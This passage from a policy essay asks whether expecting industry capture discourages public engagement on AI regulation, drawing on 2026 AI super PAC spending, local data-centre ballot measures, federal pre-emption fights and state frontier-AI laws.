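In the action model, fear raises an employee's expected loss from speaking up, while futility lowers the expected gain. Suppose an engineer values fixing a safety problem at 80 and thinks raising it has a 10% chance of success. The expected gain is 8 and the awkwardness of raising it counts as a loss of 2, so the engineer speaks up. If the engineer then sees colleagues lose their jobs, and estimates a 5% risk of a job loss valued at 200, the expected loss rises to 12 and the engineer stays quiet. Another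 engineer may feel secure but conclude that managers will ignore the warning. If that cuts the chance of success to 1%, the expected gain falls to 0.8, which is less than the loss of 2 from awkwardness, so this engineer also stays quiet.

Laws that protect whistleblowers would help the first engineer, but the second needs somebody willing to act on the warning, such as a regulator or an outside auditor. Belief in capture matters here because an employee who thinks the company controls both has no one else to turn to.

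In their letter, the three former employees worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. Proposals to rely on private bodies instead of a government regulator face the same problem, because an auditor that needs a company's permission to inspect it is open to pressure from that company. Wei and colleagues include private regulators among the bodies that an industry can capture.

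One dispute at one company can't show how many AI workers keep quiet or why, especially since those who give up don't do so publicly. The three wrote their letter after OpenAI had dismissed them, when they no longer had those jobs to lose. Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand, but also warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Like the adverts about a rigged system, this appeal combined a call to act with a reason not to.

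## Has cynicism weakened the politics of AI oversight?

Campaign spending and election results are public, unlike an employee's decision to stay quiet. In 2025 and 2026, Americans had many chances to vote, campaign and lobby over AI. If expecting capture makes people give up, those who distrust the AI industry should have stayed out of these fights. If it makes them angry, the industry's political spending should have provoked a reaction. Many people did take part, above all to oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. It is harder to tell whether distrust of the industry motivated them, because exit polls don't separate voters who expected companies to control the rules from other voters.

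### What the industry's money bought

A few years ago the AI industry barely registered in American campaign finance. In the 2026 elections, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

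The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Voters who suspected AI companies of trying to buy the election could find evidence on both sides.

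The AI super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen's firm set out to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Their main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for the Democratic nomination in a House district. The super PACs helped to beat Bores, but he lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

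The table shows that race and four from November, when Democrats won control of Congress.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Graham lost |
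| Florida's 25th District | $0.26 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.86 million for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | $0.59 million for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $0.27 million for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

These results follow party more closely than AI policy. Republicans lost three of the four November races, and in Florida the candidate backed by the network favoring light regulation beat the one backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards. Knowing only that it was a good year for Democrats would have been enough to predict most of the results in the table.

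South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash. Annie Andrews made the industry's support for her opponent a campaign issue by calling Graham "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Levine and Stiles found that an advert about the wealthy buying elections discouraged people from registering to vote. The nickname carried a similar message, but voters had an obvious way to respond, which was to vote for Andrews. One race in a Democratic year can't show that the nickname decided the result.

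Wider tallies have the same weakness. Cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had spent money in twelve of the competitive races called by the morning after the election, and the side they backed had lost nine, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). But about two-thirds of the $250 million was crypto money, and much of it backed Republicans.

The AI networks may have expected a backlash. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Observers told Sledge that the PACs had realised how far the public had soured on AI. Another explanation is that a PAC can also gain influence by giving money to candidates who are certain to win, as the crypto industry does. Its main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was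 the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

White adds that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who thinks the industry can end careers may drop a bill even if the industry spends nothing. Belief in capture then helps cause it, just as believing that everyone takes bribes can spread bribery. If so, defeats like Graham's matter even if voters had other issues in mind, because they make the threat less believable.

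### Voting on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against data centres in 40, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.

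Opposition to local data centres had been growing for months. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Annenberg's summer survey found more opposition, and in an NBC News exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed having one in their community. The exit poll covers only people who voted, so the change among all adults may be smaller.

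People opposed data centres for mostly practical reasons. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion, and Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) adds pollution. Some were also angry at officials who seemed to favour the companies. In Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, says rural Texans had noticed that the politicians closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. That is close to a belief in capture, and by this account it got people involved.

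The action model helps to explain why, since it depends on how much difference people think they can make. In a village where a few hundred votes settle the matter, neighbours can reasonably believe that an evening of canvassing might change the result. They can also see whether they succeeded, because the data centre either gets built or doesn't. Almost nobody could believe they had the same influence over a federal law on testing AI models, and if Congress passed one, people would struggle to tell whether it was working.

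Voters also had a way to make their decision hard to undo. Conserve Ohio, a group with supporters in both parties, backed measures to restrict data centres by amending the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Several Ohio measures won about 70% of the vote or more. A council can repeal an ordinary zoning rule under pressure from a developer, but changing a charter usually takes another public vote. California's privacy campaigners similarly wrote a law that legislators could strengthen but not weaken.

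Georgia's voters elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity companies. After anger over data centres' effect on bills, Democrats won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025. They kept both in November 2026 and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. People who think a regulator is too close to an industry rarely get such a direct chance to replace its members.

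Still, these votes are weak evidence about demand for AI safety rules. A person can oppose a data centre because of its water use and have no opinion about the models it runs. The burdens of a data centre also fall on its neighbours, while its benefits mostly go elsewhere, so people had strong reasons to fight it whatever they thought of the industry. The votes do rule out a simple version of the fatalist prediction, in which distrust of big companies keeps people from voting even when they could win.

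### How much AI weighs in a vote

Candidates offer a bundle of positions, so voters' opinions on AI affect who wins only if voters give the issue enough weight relative to everything else. Political scientists call this weight the issue's salience.

Suppose a voter rates one candidate 80 points better on AI and the other 10 points better on everything else. If AI makes up 5% of the decision, it adds 4 points for the first candidate and the other issues add 9.5 for the second, so the voter picks the second despite a strong opinion on AI. AI would have to make up more than 11% of the decision to change the vote. On a ballot measure about a data centre, there are no other issues to outweigh the voter's opinion on AI.

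Polls differ widely on how much AI matters to Americans. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But when Gallup asked Americans in the autumn of 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 1% named advances in computers or technology, compared with 26% who named the government and 17% the cost of living (Gallup's *Most Important Problem*).

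The difference comes partly from the questions. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, but Gallup's question makes people choose among issues. People who worry about data centres may also worry that they raise electricity bills, which Gallup would count under the cost of living. Voters in the same NBC exit poll were most concerned about the economy, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). AI probably mattered to many voters but did not decide many votes.

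Republicans are the clearest example. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates, many of whom support building more. Their opposition was sincere enough, but other issues mattered more to them. Someone who saw only their votes might conclude that they didn't mind data centres, or had given up on stopping them.

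Exit polls include only people who voted, so they would miss any fatalist who stayed at home.

Low salience can also stop popular reforms aimed at capture itself. In April 2022, Data for Progress surveyed 1,179 likely voters for the Center for Progressive Reform's *A Blueprint for “Regulatory Democracy”* (2022). By a 36-point margin, they agreed that they were less likely to trust a scientific study if a corporation with a financial interest had submitted it to a regulator. They also supported making companies disclose that they had paid for such studies, 82% to 9%. The center is an advocacy group that supports the Stop Corporate Capture Act, which contains that rule, and its questions reflect this. But even if the true margin was half as large, most voters wanted the rule, and Congress did not pass the bill. Distrust of industry research had led people to want a remedy, but few of them would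 have chosen a candidate because of it.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The AI industry's main aim in Washington has been pre-emption, which tobacco companies used against city councils. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

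In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself can't repeal them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has since contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's AI law became the test case.

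The next attempt was a draft bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In return, the largest developers would be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

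A person can oppose a federal AI bill that pre-empts state laws because they want more regulation. Suppose someone values their state's AI laws at 40 and expects companies to weaken the federal law until it is worth 20. If the federal law replaced the state laws, they would lose 20, so they would oppose it. If it left the state laws in place, they would gain from it and support it. Expecting capture therefore reduces support for some regulation, but in this case because people want to keep the rules they already have.

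The public does not strongly object to federal rules themselves. In an Annenberg poll, 52% said the federal government, rather than the states, should take the lead on regulating AI. But few people in the AI Policy Institute's poll would stop states from regulating it. Many people seem to want the federal government to lead without being able to cancel state rules.

The defeats of federal pre-emption are better evidence about officials than about the public. Governors and state attorneys general had their own powers to protect and knew how to reach senators. Ordinary people who were fatalistic about regulation could have stayed out of the fight without affecting the result.

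### What three state laws lost on the way

While Congress argued, three large states passed laws on the most advanced AI. All three require less than some legislators first proposed, or take effect later.

| Law | When the governor signed it | Main requirements | What legislators dropped or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Independent audits |
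| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Annual independent audits, among others | Audits start only in 2028 |

SB 53 was already weaker than SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed a year earlier and which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Industry associations opposed SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after legislators promised to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is a small sum for companies with more than $500 million in annual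 revenue.

These laws look more like weak capture than strong capture, in Carpenter and Moss's terms, though a fatalist could fairly point to the last column of the table. Companies now have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which nobody could make them do before. Illinois adopted the audits that California dropped and became the first state to require them every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators who lose a clause in one state can try again in another, which is one reason companies want a single national standard.

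In Europe, companies won a delay after the law had passed. The European Union's AI Act was due to apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to digital law, the European Commission proposed postponing the first set of rules by up to 16 months and the second by up to 12. It said the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Civil society groups saw the delay as a surrender to technology companies and to pressure from the United States. Both explanations could be true, since the standards were late and companies had also lobbied for more time. The delay is a reason to put less hope in AI laws, though late rules are still better than none.

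None of these laws went to a public vote, so they are a poorer guide to active demand than the data centre measures. When legislators passed them, they knew that most people supported regulation but had little sign that voters would punish them for a weaker version.

### What local officials think

Before the data centre fights, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the rise, though they can't rule out other causes.

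In both surveys combined, 72% of officials thought regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would benefit the country, and 58% wanted stronger antitrust rules. They weren't hostile to rules on business, and there is no sign that the industry had won them over.

But they were badly prepared. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Some of them have since had to decide whether to allow a data centre. Capture is easiest when officials depend on a company for information about its own project. A town council that has never dealt with a gigawatt of new electricity demand may have to rely on the developer's estimate of the effect on bills. The recall in Piqua suggests that voters don't excuse inexperience.

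### Why Congress has been slow

If most people want AI regulated and few politicians object in principle, widespread fatalism is one possible explanation for the lack of a federal law. There are at least four others, and most of them have better evidence.

Low salience alone can explain inaction, even if voters haven't lost hope. A member of Congress risks very little by ignoring a popular bill on AI testing if almost no voters base their vote on it, but takes a real risk by offending a super PAC like Leading the Future, which has roughly $20 million left to spend.

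Partisanship divides politicians more than the public. An Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers (24%) and the smallest partisan gap. Members of Congress are further apart, at least on data centres. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republican members average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026). Rouhandeh argues that Trump's economic platform, which relies on the AI industry, has tied Republicans in Congress to the issue. Their voters mostly oppose data centres nearby, so these members are following their party or their donors more than public opinion.

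Wei and colleagues found that companies often cite competition with China when making their case to officials. This argument seems to persuade the public less. Stanciuc mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. The argument may still slow legislation, since reluctant lawmakers can use it as a respectable reason to wait.

Lobbying is the hardest factor to separate from the others, because companies can exploit the issue's low salience, donate to the party that already agrees with them and supply the argument about China. Pre-emption also slows lawmaking, for reasons that have little to do with public hopelessness. Companies want any federal law to override state laws, and many Democrats refuse to accept that, so even a bill with new safeguards stalls.

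If fatalism were the main obstacle, it should have held back the states too, since the same people fail to press both Congress and their state legislatures. Yet California, New York and Illinois passed AI laws. The comparison is imperfect, because Democrats control all three state governments and some people trust state officials more than federal ones. Party control will also change in Washington in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place at first, but thinks it could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. If it does, the change will have come from an election in which about half of voters considered AI a major factor but very few considered it the most important issue.
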